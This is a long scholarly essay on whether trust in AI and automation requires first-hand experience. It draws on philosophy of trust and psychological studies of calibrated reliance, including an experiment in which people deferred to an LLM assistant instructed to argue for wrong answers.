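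In the case of the cart, much of this disagreement is about the word "trust". Both sides can agree that the nurse has stopped checking, that he expects the right packets, and that it would be inappropriate for him to resent the machine. Ryan thinks the word still does harm, because calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. He may be right about some companies' publicity, but people can use the word without making that mistake, as when they say they trust a bridge but still hold its builders responsible if it collapses.

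### What experience adds if people can only rely on machines

If Ryan and Ullmann-Margalit are right, trials and experience are both evidence of how likely the cart is to fail. A year on the wards may be much better evidence than the maker's 3,000 deliveries, and it may reveal faults that the trials missed. But after that year the nurse still only relies on the cart, as he did on the first morning, though his grounds for doing so may be better or worse.

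It would then make no sense to tell the manager to wait until she has moral trust in the cart, because she could never have it. The same requirement would also stop her from using the hospital's lifts and clocks.

The manager's decision to rely on the cart may also depend on factors unrelated to how well it works. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* points out that reliance responds to practical reasons in a way that trust does not. A shortage of porters, for instance, gives her a reason to rely on the cart without making a wrong delivery any less likely.

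These philosophers also don't tie trust between people closely to experience. Baier observes that people often trust strangers, such as when asking for directions in a foreign city. She says reasonable trust requires good grounds for confidence in the other person's goodwill, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference, which may be all the tourist has. Ryan, following Onora O'Neill, goes further and argues that competent people who see the same evidence should reach similar judgements of reliability but may reasonably differ over whom to trust, and that people sometimes make peace treaties with those who have broken their word before.

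On this view, a track record is mainly evidence of reliability, and trust can exceed it or fall short of it. This is almost the reverse of the thesis. Experience with the cart would improve the manager's estimate of its reliability, but moral trust, where it is possible at all, could be placed in a stranger.

### Trust as an expectation that a contract will hold

Other philosophers and computer scientists have looked for a sense of "trustworthy" that would suit machines. Philip Nickel, Maarten Franssen and Peter Kroes (2010) considered the technologies most likely to qualify, including intelligent systems that interact with their users and large systems made up of both people and technology. They concluded that a concept of trust that attributes motives does not apply straightforwardly even to these. Their conclusions agree with most of Ryan's argument, but they think "trustworthy technology"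 can still mean something, as long as the meaning is very different from what people mean when they call a friend trustworthy.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* offers a more detailed substitute. It borrows Hawley's idea that trust concerns a commitment, and calls the commitment a contract, which can be any stated behaviour that users find useful. One contract for the cart might be that it unlocks a drawer only for the right patient, and another that it keeps patients' names private. A person trusts the system to keep a contract if they believe it can and accept being vulnerable to what it does. The nurse might trust the cart to keep one contract but not the other.

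In the paper, the developer has the obligation to carry out the agreement and the system needs only the capability, although the word "contract" could suggest that the cart has bound itself to something. Hawley could reasonably say that the trust is therefore in the developer.

The paper also restricts "trust", awkwardly, to automation to which the user attributes intent, and treats other cases as reliance. Two nurses might both stop reading the labels after the same training and the same uneventful month, but if only one of them thinks of the cart as having a mind, only that nurse trusts it by this definition. The distinction is of little use to the manager, who needs to know whether either nurse should be reading the labels.

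The paper calls trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, and proposes a way to test this. Researchers measure how much people trust a system, make the system worse or better, and measure again. If the nurse trusts the cart because of its handsome touchscreen, engineers could double its error rate without reducing his trust, so his trust is unwarranted even if the cart is good. Trust based on test results should fall if a worse cart produces worse results.

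Warranted trust has two possible causes. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding how the system makes decisions and agreeing that it should make them that way. For example, a pharmacist might learn that the cart scans the patient's wristband before it unlocks anything, and consider that the right procedure. She doesn't need a track record for this, but she does need to understand the system's actual process, which is feasible for a simple rule and may not be for a large AI model.

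Extrinsic trust comes from behaviour. The paper compares it to trusting a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses, or one who graduated from an institute known for examining its students rigorously. It groups the first doctor's track record with the second's evaluation because each is a sign of a good doctor. It describes extrinsic trust as "in essence, trust in the evaluation scheme". The system must be capable of keeping the contract, and only a capable system must be able to pass the evaluation.

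According to the paper, data from actual use are the most realistic guide to general performance unless conditions change over time, but nobody controls which cases turn up. Test sets are an imperfect substitute, but a tester can design them around a particular contract. For example, she could arrange fifty deliveries to patients with identical surnames, which the hospital might not see in years.

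On this account, the manager's trust in the cart can be warranted before its first delivery, depending on how well the trials match her wards and whether the tester counted the right mistakes. A year of service would give her better evidence on both points, but that evidence would support the same kind of trust.

The paper also lists a route by proxy, in which an expert inspects the system and other people go by the expert's opinion. The expert need not trust the system herself, because she may never be vulnerable to it. The paper says that whether the others should believe her is a matter of trust between people. A manager who cannot judge the trials herself therefore has to decide whether to trust the person who ran them.

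### Trust in makers, testers and regulators

Perhaps people who say they trust a machine really trust whoever made or approved it. Ryan accepts trust of this kind. He says users of eBay rely on its website and algorithms, but trust the company, or the people in it, to protect them from fraud and deal with sellers who cheat. In *Trust in engineering*, Nickel describes trust in engineers as indirect, since people rely directly on the artefacts, which the engineers "stand behind".

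Suppose the nurse's clock stopped because of a weak spring. If nobody could have known about the spring, he is only disappointed. If the maker knew and sold the clock anyway, the nurse can feel betrayed by the maker. Baier took feeling betrayed as a sign of trust, and that reaction is appropriate in the second case, even though the clock is the same, because it is directed at a person.

Three recent replies to the argument against trusting machines do not require a machine to have goodwill. Sanchez, Russo and Conover (2025) maintain that trust and trustworthiness are properties of a network in which people still play a fundamental role, not of the artefact alone. Donati (2024), in *Human-AI interactions*, accepts some talk of trust in autonomous agents but denies that trust in its full, genuine sense applies to them. *Keep Trusting* defends the phrase "trustworthy AI" against the charge that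 it is a category mistake, but admits that there is still no consensus on what makes an AI system trustworthy.

Trusting the people behind a machine raises a separate problem, because the maker is usually a company and the regulator an agency. Ullmann-Margalit considers "trust" a misnomer when applied to institutions, but not "distrust". According to *Trusting groups* (Bennett, 2023), Hawley was also sceptical, mainly because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance did not apply to groups. Bennett defends trust in groups by appealing to their commitments. That seems the better view for a company that sells medical equipment, since it can make and break contracts, and its customers can fairly resent it for breaking one even when nobody can say which employee was at fault.

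The maker's record therefore matters when a system has none of its own. The cart's maker may have sold lifts for thirty years, and the manager can find out whether it reported faults promptly and recalled dangerous models. Experience still counts, as it did for the passenger on the new type of aircraft, but here it is experience of the company.

A commitment can exist before there is any record at all. On the day of the sale the maker can promise to stop every cart after a wrong delivery and to send the hospital its full fault reports. If the manager believes that it has taken on that commitment and relies on it to keep its word, she trusts it on Hawley's account, although neither of them has any experience of the other. (Whether having someone answerable for failures helps to justify using the cart is a further question.)

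A new company with no earlier products is harder to judge. Ullmann-Margalit says that when there is not enough reason either to trust or to distrust someone, we need to presume one or the other, and later evidence can overturn that presumption. She doubts that distrust is automatically the right choice. However, her analysis concerns individuals, and when a manager presumes that a new company can be trusted, the patients bear the risk.

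A maker with an excellent record and good intentions can still be wrong about its machine. If a company has sold lifts honestly for thirty years, that is good evidence that it will not hide a fault it has found in its first medicine cart, but much weaker evidence that it has found the cart's faults. If the cart takes a packet to the wrong bed, the nurse can feel betrayed if the maker broke its word, or let down if it was careless. If the maker did neither, he can only be disappointed, as he would be with a clock that kept bad time.

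## How trust begins and how experience changes it

Most psychologists who study trust ask what makes it rise or fall, not whether a machine can deserve it. Their early models described trust within couples and among colleagues, and automation researchers later borrowed them. In several of these models trust grows with experience, which seems to support the thesis that only experience produces trust. However, a model of trust also has to explain why people trust partners, colleagues and machines they have only just encountered.

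### Partners and colleagues

Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985), in *Trust in close relationships*, divided trust between romantic partners into predictability, dependability and faith. Suppose that for two years a woman's husband has come home when he said he would. If she expects the same tonight, she finds his behaviour predictable. If she concludes that he is the kind of man who keeps his word, even about things he has never promised before, she finds him dependable. Faith goes beyond anything she has seen him do. She may feel sure he would look after her through a long illness, although neither of them has ever had one.

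Rempel and his colleagues expected trust to develop in that order as a relationship matures. In this model, most components of trust require experience, because nobody can learn that a partner is predictable before the partner has done anything. Even faith, which goes beyond the evidence, develops only after a person has seen a good deal of evidence.

The evidence for this order is weak. The survey in *Trust in close relationships* covered established couples, so it could not show what their trust was like at the start. In a retrospective forty years later, *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, Rempel calls the study "seriously under-powered" and its results preliminary.

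In a larger comparison, reported in *The Development of Trust in Romantic Relationships*, Campbell and Camanto (2025) gave an updated version of the 1985 questionnaire to 387 people whose relationships were less than six months old and 460 whose relationships had lasted more than five years. Trust was as high in the new relationships as in the old ones, and if anything slightly higher. The same was true of predictability, dependability and faith separately, so people in new relationships rated their partners as predictable when they had hardly had time to find out.

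Campbell and Camanto did not follow the same couples over time, and couples who never came to trust each other had presumably separated within five years. Those separations should have made the long relationships look more trusting, but they did not. Campbell and Camanto suggest that the questionnaire measures how comfortable people are with their present vulnerability, not how much they have at stake. Someone who risks a spoiled weekend with a new partner might score six out of seven, and so might someone with a shared mortgage and two children, who risks far more. Perhaps experience mainly increases what people are willing to risk. A hospital could similarly trust a cart with clean linen on the first day and with dangerous drugs after a year, without anyone's rating of it changing.

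The effect of experience on trust also depends on how people interpret that experience. Rempel describes a study with Paul Miller that used two years of data from couples. Changes in trust depended less on how partners behaved in a conflict than on the motives people attributed to them. Those who credited a partner with good motives, even after what they considered bad behaviour, tended to trust more two years later.

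*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, regardless of whether one can monitor or control that party. A nurse who is ready to hand over medicine without reading the label comes close to this definition, but Mayer and colleagues reserve it for parties who seem to act by choice. In their example, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it.

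In their model, people trust those they see as having ability, integrity and benevolence. A junior employee wants a mentor who knows the profession and the company, keeps to principles the employee accepts, and wishes the employee well for reasons other than personal gain. A lack of any of these can undermine trust. For example, an able and honest manager with no attachment to an employee might use the employee's confession of a mistake to help the company at the employee's expense. Being able to predict someone's behavior is not enough for trust either. An employee may keep quiet because he is certain that his boss punishes anyone who brings bad news.

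In this model, people differ in their general propensity to trust, which determines how far they trust somebody they know nothing about. They can then hear about the person's integrity from others, but they usually need their own dealings with the person to judge whether he or she is benevolent towards them. Each time they take a risk on the person, the outcome changes their view of that person's ability, integrity or benevolence, and therefore how much they trust him or her next time.

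Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from acting on it. In their model, a person takes a risk when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive. By this rule, the manager might trust the cart equally with vitamins and insulin but send only the vitamins, because she sees more risk in sending insulin.

They also noticed a version of the hospital's difficulty. An employee may have to make himself vulnerable to a manager before he can find out whether she is benevolent. Strict supervision doesn't solve this, because people who behave well under supervision may be responding to it. The cart is easier to assess. Checking it takes time, but the results are still good evidence, because the cart will not deliver more carefully when a nurse is reading the labels.

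### Trust without a history

Initial trust is the trust people hold before any first-hand experience of a person or system. A ward sister shows it when she gives the keys of the drug cupboard to an agency nurse she met ten minutes ago. Such trust puzzled researchers who thought trust had to build up from past dealings.

In 1998, McKnight, Cummings and Chervany proposed a model in which initial trust comes from institutions, categories and disposition. Lee and See used the model to discuss machines in their 2004 review, *Trust in Automation*, and Robert, Dennis and Hung used it for teams that work mostly online in *Individual Swift Trust and Knowledge-Based Trust* (2009).

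Institutions provide safety nets such as regulations and legal remedies. The sister knows that a regulator has registered the agency nurse and could strike her off. She also sees the nurse as one of a group, trained nurses, and gives her the trust she has in that group. Disposition is the sister's general readiness to trust people, which matters most when the situation is ambiguous and less as she gets to know the nurse. As with the passenger on the new type of aircraft, some of this trust comes from experience with others, but none from experience with this nurse.

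*Swift Trust and Temporary Groups* (Meyerson, Weick and colleagues, 1996) describes "swift trust" in temporary groups. Members cannot wait until they know more to judge one another, so they rely on whatever information is available. According to Robert and colleagues, members import trust from other settings. They might assume that a new teammate is good with numbers because he is an accountant, or accept him because somebody they already trust does.

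Robert and colleagues tested whether swift trust later gives way to trust based on knowledge. They varied the characteristics of a future team member and measured participants' trust in that person before and after giving them information about the person's past behaviour. At first, trust depended mainly on participants' own disposition and on the category they put the person in. Once they had enough information about behaviour, trust depended most on their views of the person's ability, integrity and benevolence, and the influence of swift trust declined.

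Participants learned about the behaviour of people they had yet to work with, so this result supports the thesis less than it seems to. Information about a record replaced swift trust, and the hospital manager could get that information from a file.

Initial trust in machines has similar sources. The nurse may trust the cart because the hospital's buyers approved it, because other hospital robots have worked well, or because he generally likes machines. Lee and See cite an experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller on rumour. False alarms normally make people slower to respond to a warning system, but this effect disappeared when people heard gossip that false alarms were rarer than they really were. Lee and See also warn that trust based on categories can collapse in abnormal circumstances, because the category's assurances no longer apply.

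### From stages to kinds of information

In 1987, Bonnie Muir applied the stages of trust between partners to automation. On her account, an operator first finds a machine's behaviour predictable, then judges the machine dependable, and finally has faith that it will cope with situations nobody has seen it handle. If trust developed this way, people would have little trust in a new machine until they had used it for a while.

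Muir had predicted that trust would depend first on predictability, then on dependability, and then on faith. When she and Moray tested this in 1996 with people operating a simulated plant, they found the reverse order. Lee and See point out that the operators had received a written description of what the automation was for and began with a high level of trust in its purpose. The description gave them a reason to trust the automation before they had seen what it did.

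Lee and See concluded that these are different kinds of information and need not come in any fixed order. Information about performance describes what the automation does and has done, such as how many deliveries the cart has made correctly. Information about process describes how it works, such as the rule that the cart scans a wristband before it unlocks a drawer. Information about purpose describes why its designers built it and whether people are using it as they intended. An example is a statement that the maker designed the cart for routine medicines on flat floors.

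These roughly match the ability, integrity and benevolence of Mayer and colleagues, though purpose fits least well. Lee and See accept that automation has no intentions of its own, but say it embodies its designers' intentions. They also think people infer one kind of information from another. A pharmacist who understands the wristband rule can estimate how the cart will perform, and a nurse who has watched the cart work can guess the rule. Trust tends to be more robust when it rests on several kinds of information rather than one.

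The order in which trust develops depends on which information arrives first. On its first morning, the cart has no history of performance on the wards, but there may be a manual, an engineer's explanation and the maker's trial results. In Lee and See's account, evaluation can affect all three bases of trust. It can show how the cart performed in trials, test whether the scanner controls the drawers, and establish which uses the design suits.

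### Trust from one trial to the next

In a 1992 experiment, Lee and Moray measured how trust changes during use. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the experiment. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control automatically or by hand. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. The researchers introduced pump faults on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply after the faults.

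Lee and Moray fitted an equation to these ratings, which Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, write as:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Trust}(t) ={}& \phi_1\,\text{Trust}(t-1) + A_1\,\text{Performance}(t) + A_1\phi_2\,\text{Performance}(t-1)\\ &+ A_2\,\text{Fault}(t) + A_2\phi_3\,\text{Fault}(t-1) + a(t)\end{aligned}$$

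Here t is the trial number. The coefficient φ₁ is the share of the previous trial's trust that carries over. A₁ and A₂ measure how strongly the plant's output and a fault affect trust, while φ₂ and φ₃ allow for a further effect from the previous trial. The last term, a(t), is variation the equation does not explain.

Because trust carries over from one trial to the next, it stays lower for some time after a fault ends. Suppose φ₁ is 0.6 and a single fault lowers trust by 3 points. Ignoring the terms for the previous trial's output and fault, trust will still be 1.8 points lower on the first trial after the fault, about 1.1 points lower on the second, and about 0.2 points lower on the fifth. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a study with the same kind of simulated plant, similarly found that faults affected trust over several trials.

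The equation describes how trust changes, but not where it comes from at the start. On the first trial, the term for earlier trust needs a value from somewhere else, such as the operator's training or disposition, so an operator can trust a system before having any experience with it. Experience soon outweighs this starting value. With φ₁ at 0.6, an operator who begins 4 points more trusting than a colleague will be only about 0.02 points ahead after ten trials of identical performance.

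Lee and See report that a fault in one controller did not lower the operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Similarly, a nurse could lose trust in the cart's drawers after one jammed and still trust its steering.

Operators' use of the automation depended on both their trust in it and their confidence in their own skill. Those who trusted it little and thought highly of their own skill tended to take manual control, while those with low self-confidence tended to rely on the automation. According to Lee and See, an equation that included trust and self-confidence accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in operators' reliance in a later study by Lee and Moray. That is a good fit, but it comes from a simulated plant where people made the same choice repeatedly. Conditions on a ward are less controlled, and a nurse may have no practical way to take over from the cart.

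### When trust needs use in order to grow

Muir and Moray found that operators used automation they trusted and monitored it less, and rejected automation they distrusted. Lee and See described a feedback loop based on findings like these. People who distrust a system don't use it, so they learn little about it and their trust is unlikely to grow. People who trust it use it and see it work. Small initial differences in trust can therefore become large ones. For example, if one operator is slightly more inclined to trust an automatic controller than another, the first may switch it on and come to trust it a great deal, while the second runs the plant by hand and ends up trusting it less than before.

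Lee and See write that "in most cases automation must be relied upon for trust to grow". This may be the best support for the thesis in the psychological models. However, the claim concerns the growth of trust and allows for exceptions, and it rests on the fact that people usually have to use a machine to see what it does. For example, an operator who has taken manual control of a pump cannot see how the automatic controller would have handled it. But someone using a device that highlights possible targets on a screen can watch how often it is right without acting on its suggestions.

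The hospital could make the cart more like the target device by having it carry dummy packets for a month while porters delivered the real ones. Nurses could see where each packet ended up, so they would have first-hand experience of the cart on their own ward. But the cart would still have no track record, because no patient would have relied on it.

In a 2015 review, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir divided learned trust, the part of trust that comes from what people know about a system, into initial and dynamic. Initial learned trust rests on what people know before they use the system, including its reputation and their experience with similar systems. Dynamic learned trust changes as they use the system and see how well it performs. A nurse's trust in a new system is initial on the first morning and partly dynamic a month later.

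On this division, dynamic learned trust requires experience with the system by definition, but initial learned trust is also trust and does not require it. Only the stage models make experience a condition of most trust, and the findings of Campbell and Camanto and of Muir and Moray count against the order of stages those models propose. Mayer and colleagues, Lee and Moray, and Lee and See treat experience as one input to trust, and none of them holds that people must use a system before they can trust it at all.

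### How quickly experience takes over

If test results and experience both affect trust, their relative weight matters. Yang and colleagues describe a model in which trust at any moment follows a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. Two positive numbers, *s* for successes and *f* for failures, determine its shape. The predicted level of trust is the curve's average, *s*/(*s* + *f*). In the simplest version, each success adds 1 to *s* and each failure adds 1 to *f*. The larger *s* + *f* is, the narrower the curve and the less a new observation moves it.

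Late deliveries are common enough to illustrate the model, but wrong deliveries would probably be too rare. Suppose the maker reports that the cart arrived on time in 90% of its trials. A nurse who believes this starts with trust of 0.90. How she responds to a late delivery depends on how much weight she gives the report. If she gives it the weight of 10 deliveries on her own ward, she starts with *s* = 9 and *f* = 1; if 100, she starts with *s* = 90 and *f* = 10.

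The cart is on time for 12 of the first 20 deliveries on her ward, which has a slow lift. With the lighter starting weight, *s* becomes 9 + 12 = 21 and *f* becomes 1 + 8 = 9, so her trust falls to 21/30, or 0.70. With the heavier weight, it falls only to 102/120, or 0.85. The table continues the calculation to 200 deliveries, with 60% still on time.

| Weight of the maker's report | At the start | If the first delivery is late | After 20 deliveries, 8 late | After 200 deliveries, 80 late |
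|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 deliveries | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 100 deliveries | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 10 deliveries, with each failure counting double | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

Experience has as much influence as the report once the number of deliveries equals the report's weight, 10 deliveries in one case and 100 in the other. Suppose the nurse calls the pharmacy to check on the cart whenever her trust is below 0.8. At first she won't call. If the cart is on time for 60% of deliveries from the start, she will begin calling after about 5 deliveries with the lighter weight and about 50 with the heavier one.

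The last row of the table reflects what Yang and colleagues call negativity bias, the tendency for failures to change trust more than successes do. If each failure counts double, trust keeps falling as deliveries accumulate and eventually approaches 0.43, well below the 60% of deliveries that arrive on time. More experience of the same kind would not correct this. (The nurse might reasonably worry more about late deliveries than she is pleased by punctual ones, but then her trust rating is no longer an estimate of how often the cart is late.)

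In Lee and Moray's equation, a fault has the same effect on the thousandth trial as on the tenth, but in the Beta model each observation matters less as *s* and *f* grow, so trust stabilizes. Yang and colleagues list this as one of the regular ways an average person's trust changes. Stable trust is convenient when the machine stays the same, but could be dangerous if a software update makes the cart worse after a year of good service.

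In this model, the thesis about experience becomes a claim about the weight of the maker's report. A nurse who gave the report a tenth of the weight of one delivery would also start at 0.90, but would fall to 0.08 after a single late delivery. Her initial trust would be high but very fragile, which is how researchers often describe swift trust. People who say that evaluation gives no real trust may have this fragility in mind. But the model doesn't require test results to have so little weight, and a nurse who knew that the maker's earlier reports had been accurate might give them much more.

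### Causes of trust and grounds for trust

All of these models describe how people come to trust, and a good description may include people's mistakes. Lee and See judge whether trust is appropriate by comparing it with what the automation can do. They call it overtrust when trust exceeds the automation's capability and distrust when trust falls short of it. They want trust to match capability (calibration), to differ greatly when capability differs greatly (resolution), and to follow differences between functions and occasions (specificity). A nurse who trusts the cart to find the right bed, but not to arrive by eight when the lifts are busy, may be better placed than a colleague who has one opinion of the whole machine.

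Lee and See give examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. When a navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefits of using them.

Experience does not reliably prevent these errors. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, 75 people tried to recognise pictures they had seen earlier. On each of 40 trials, they chose between two pictures, received a recommendation from an automated aid, made a final choice and rated their trust in the aid. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the participant. Trust fell further after a wrong recommendation if the participant's final answer was also wrong, and rose further after a correct one if the participant's first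 answer had been wrong.

An error by the aid is equally good evidence about its reliability whether or not the person manages to ignore it, but people seem to have judged the aid partly by their own outcomes. After the same mistake by the cart, a nurse who catches the wrong packet might similarly lose less trust in it than one whose patient swallowed the pills.

The order of experiences can also affect trust more than it should. Lee and See cite a study by Fox and Boehm-Davis in which people trusted automation less when it started out unreliable and improved than when it started out reliable and declined. A cart that performs badly in its first week, perhaps because of a fault the maker has since repaired, may never regain the trust its present performance deserves.

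The Beta model describes trust, but it can also serve as a standard for trust only if the chance of success stays the same, each delivery is independent of the others and the starting numbers fairly represent the earlier evidence. Under those conditions, adding one for each success or failure is the correct update according to probability theory. How much weight the maker's report should get then depends on how well the trials represent deliveries on the ward. But the weight that fits a nurse's ratings may come from the maker's reputation or a persuasive demonstration, and the model will predict her trust equally well.

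The standard also assumes that somebody sees the failures. Lee and See point out that people may monitor a highly trusted system less, so their trust can keep growing even if faults occasionally occur. If the nurse stops reading labels after a good month, he will usually learn of a wrong packet only when a patient notices it or becomes ill. He will count any wrong delivery that nobody catches as another success.

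## Experiments that compare reported test results with first-hand use

The Beta model does not predict how much weight a nurse gives the maker's report, which can be any positive number. Experimenters can measure something close to this weight by giving people a figure for a machine's accuracy, letting them use the machine, and seeing how much the figure still affects them afterwards.

### What people do with a stated accuracy

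Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, ran three such experiments with members of the public recruited online. Participants read about real speed dates, including one dater's ratings of the other, and predicted whether that dater would want a second meeting. They then saw a machine-learning model's prediction and could change their own.

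In the first experiment, 1,994 people each judged 40 dates. The researchers told some of them that the model had scored 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% on a large set of earlier cases, and told the others nothing about its accuracy. The researchers had built four models with those scores, but all four made the same predictions about the 40 dates, so only the stated figure differed between the groups. Halfway through, a screen showed participants their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

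Yin and colleagues used two measures of how often participants followed the model. The agreement fraction is the share of all final predictions that matched the model's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant then adopted the model's prediction. For example, a participant who first disagrees with the model on 8 of 20 dates and switches on 2 of them has an agreement fraction of 14/20, or 0.70, and a switch fraction of 2/8, or 0.25. At the end, participants also rated from 1 to 10 how much they had trusted the model during each half.

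For each measure, the table gives the effect size η², the share of the variation among participants that the stated accuracy accounts for.

| Measure | Before participants saw the 80% score | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Switch fraction | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Participants' own ratings | 4.9% | 0.8% |

Before participants had seen a score, they followed a model more if they had heard that it was 90% or 95% accurate than if they had heard 60%, 70% or nothing. A test result alone therefore changed what people did, although most of the variation between them had other causes. After they saw a score, the effect shrank to about a fifth of its earlier size, and only wide gaps in reported accuracy, mostly between 60% and 90% or more, still made a detectable difference. Paying some participants an extra ten cents for each correct prediction had no detectable effect,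 but behavior with so little at stake is a poor guide to what people would do with medicines.

In the second experiment, 757 people heard that the model's accuracy was either 60% or 90%, and the model then scored either 55% or 100% on the first 20 dates. People who had heard 90% still followed the model more than people who had heard 60% when it scored 100%, but the stated accuracy no longer had a detectable effect when it scored 55%.

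The third experiment, with 1,042 people, suggests that this result depends on how far apart the claims are. Even after the model scored 55%, people who had heard a claim of 90% followed it more than people who had heard a claim of 50%. Yin and colleagues also varied the model's score in the first half while keeping its predictions in the second half the same for everybody. People followed the model more after a higher score, whichever claim they had heard at the start.

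Participants had good reason to drop the 90% claim after a score of 55%. A model that is right about 90% of such dates would get 11 or fewer out of 20 less than once in 10,000 attempts. But a model that is right about 60% of them would also get 20 out of 20 less than once in 10,000 attempts. A perfect score discredits the low claim about as thoroughly, yet the low claim went on holding people back. (The comparison is rough, because the two groups judged different dates.)

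People who had been told the model was 95% accurate agreed with it more after learning that it had scored only 80%. Yin and colleagues think this is because participants were comparing the model with themselves, and only 68 of the 1,994 had done as well as it had in the first half. In one exception, when the model had a stated accuracy of 90% and scored 55%, even people who had scored lower did not follow it significantly more.

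These experiments compare testing with experience less well than they appear to. Participants never learned whether the model was right about a particular date, so they observed its accuracy only by reading a second percentage. This is more like a manager reading incident reports than a nurse spending months on the ward. The model's errors also harmed nobody, so the two fractions measure reliance, which may differ from people's willingness to depend on a machine that could hurt someone.

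### Introductions that were wrong

In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers gave people longer to learn from experience how reliable an automated aid was. Participants did two tasks at once with help from the aid, which was right 75% of the time. The researchers told some participants the true figure, others 90% and others 60%. One experiment lasted two days and the other lasted four.

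At first, all the participants expected the aid to perform as they had heard it would. After the first day, those who had heard 90% had an accurate view of it, but those who had heard 60% kept underestimating it until the end of both experiments.

One possible reason is that errors stand out. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people often underestimate imperfect automation, perhaps because they expect machines to be flawless and react badly to mistakes. That tendency would quickly lower an inflated expectation and keep a low one low. It might also explain why the 60% claim still had an effect after a perfect score in Yin and colleagues' second experiment.

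The false claims made little difference to how much people used the aid. Use mostly stayed level or grew with experience. So people can misjudge a machine for days and still work with it much as others do. If the cart's maker cautiously understated its accuracy, the nurses might think poorly of the cart through months of good service but still load it as often as they would have otherwise.

Other researchers have found a similar gap between what people think of a machine and what they do with it. In *Human Trust in Automation in a Phishing Context*, Chen, Proctor and Li (2016) studied an aid that warns users about phishing emails, fraudulent messages that seem to come from a trustworthy sender. They distinguished description (telling users the aid's actual reliability) from experience (giving users feedback on their choices). In two later experiments, reported in *The description-experience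 gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, Chen, Mishler and colleagues (2018) found that feedback improved the calibration of both people's behaviour and their ratings of the aid, while description raised only the trust they reported. Similarly, a nurse who has read about 3,000 trials without a wrong delivery might say she trusts the cart more but still read every label.

This conflicts with the first half of Yin and colleagues' experiments, where a stated figure did change behaviour. Their participants saw the figure again beside every prediction and had no score to compare it with, which may account for the difference. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, a study of mine detection, also cites earlier work that supports reporting reliability, in which operators who knew an aid's reliability came to trust it and rely on it more appropriately than operators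 who did not. But in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) used familiar analogies to explain what a system's accuracy meant, which helped people understand it but did not necessarily lead them to rely on the system any better.

### Rare failures

The phrase "description-experience gap" comes from research on gambling. In 2004, Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev compared people who read the odds of a gamble with people who had to learn them by pressing buttons, each press producing one outcome. Those who read the odds chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, while those who pressed buttons chose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they were.

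Hertwig and colleagues considered two causes of this underweighting. People who draw a small sample may see a rare outcome less often than its probability predicts, or not at all. They also seem to give too much weight to the outcomes they saw last.

Suppose the cart takes one packet in 500 to the wrong bed. A nurse who reads this in a report knows that the mistake can happen, but she may overestimate how often it does and worry too much about it. Her colleague, who has watched 100 deliveries, most likely saw no errors and may conclude that the cart doesn't make that mistake.

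Late deliveries are different, because if the lift is slow, 100 deliveries will include many late ones. The colleague's experience is therefore a fair sample, and it comes from the right ward. Chen and colleagues describe their phishing results as extending the gap from rare events to common ones, but they found that description and feedback differed in how far they changed behaviour, which is a different effect from ignoring rare failures.

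### Use without feedback

People can learn from using a machine only if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people don't find out. Undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability, and said how sure they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant and answered those again. The researchers had instructed the assistant, a large language model, to argue for a particular answer each time.

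In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and Jones and colleagues counted how many participants switched to its answer. The 123 participants in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation, but the 128 in the second did not.

The third experiment randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. It also made the last question harder for the assistant, which now had to argue against a correct answer that the participant felt very sure of. Of the people who talked to the assistant, 106 received feedback and 97 did not.

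| Adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation | Assistant right in all of the first four | Right in two | Right in none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, feedback | 67% | Not included | 21% |
| Experiment 3, no feedback | 38% | Not included | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not make people less likely to defer to the assistant. The difference between 38% and 48% is not statistically significant. Feedback helped a good deal, but in the first experiment 61% of people still deferred to an assistant they had just seen fail four times.

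The participants without feedback could partly tell good advice from bad. In the early conversations of the second experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them, an assistant that was always right persuaded them 83% of the time, and one that was always wrong persuaded them only 53% of the time. Afterwards they also rated the always-wrong assistant as wrong more often. But resisting some of the bad advice didn't make them more careful with later advice.

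This result might be due to the assistants' skill at arguing, which a cart doesn't have. To check, Jones and colleagues gave other participants in the third experiment only a one-line message stating an answer, with no argument. These messages persuaded far fewer people, but the pattern was similar. With feedback, 25% followed the source that had always been right and 6% followed the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

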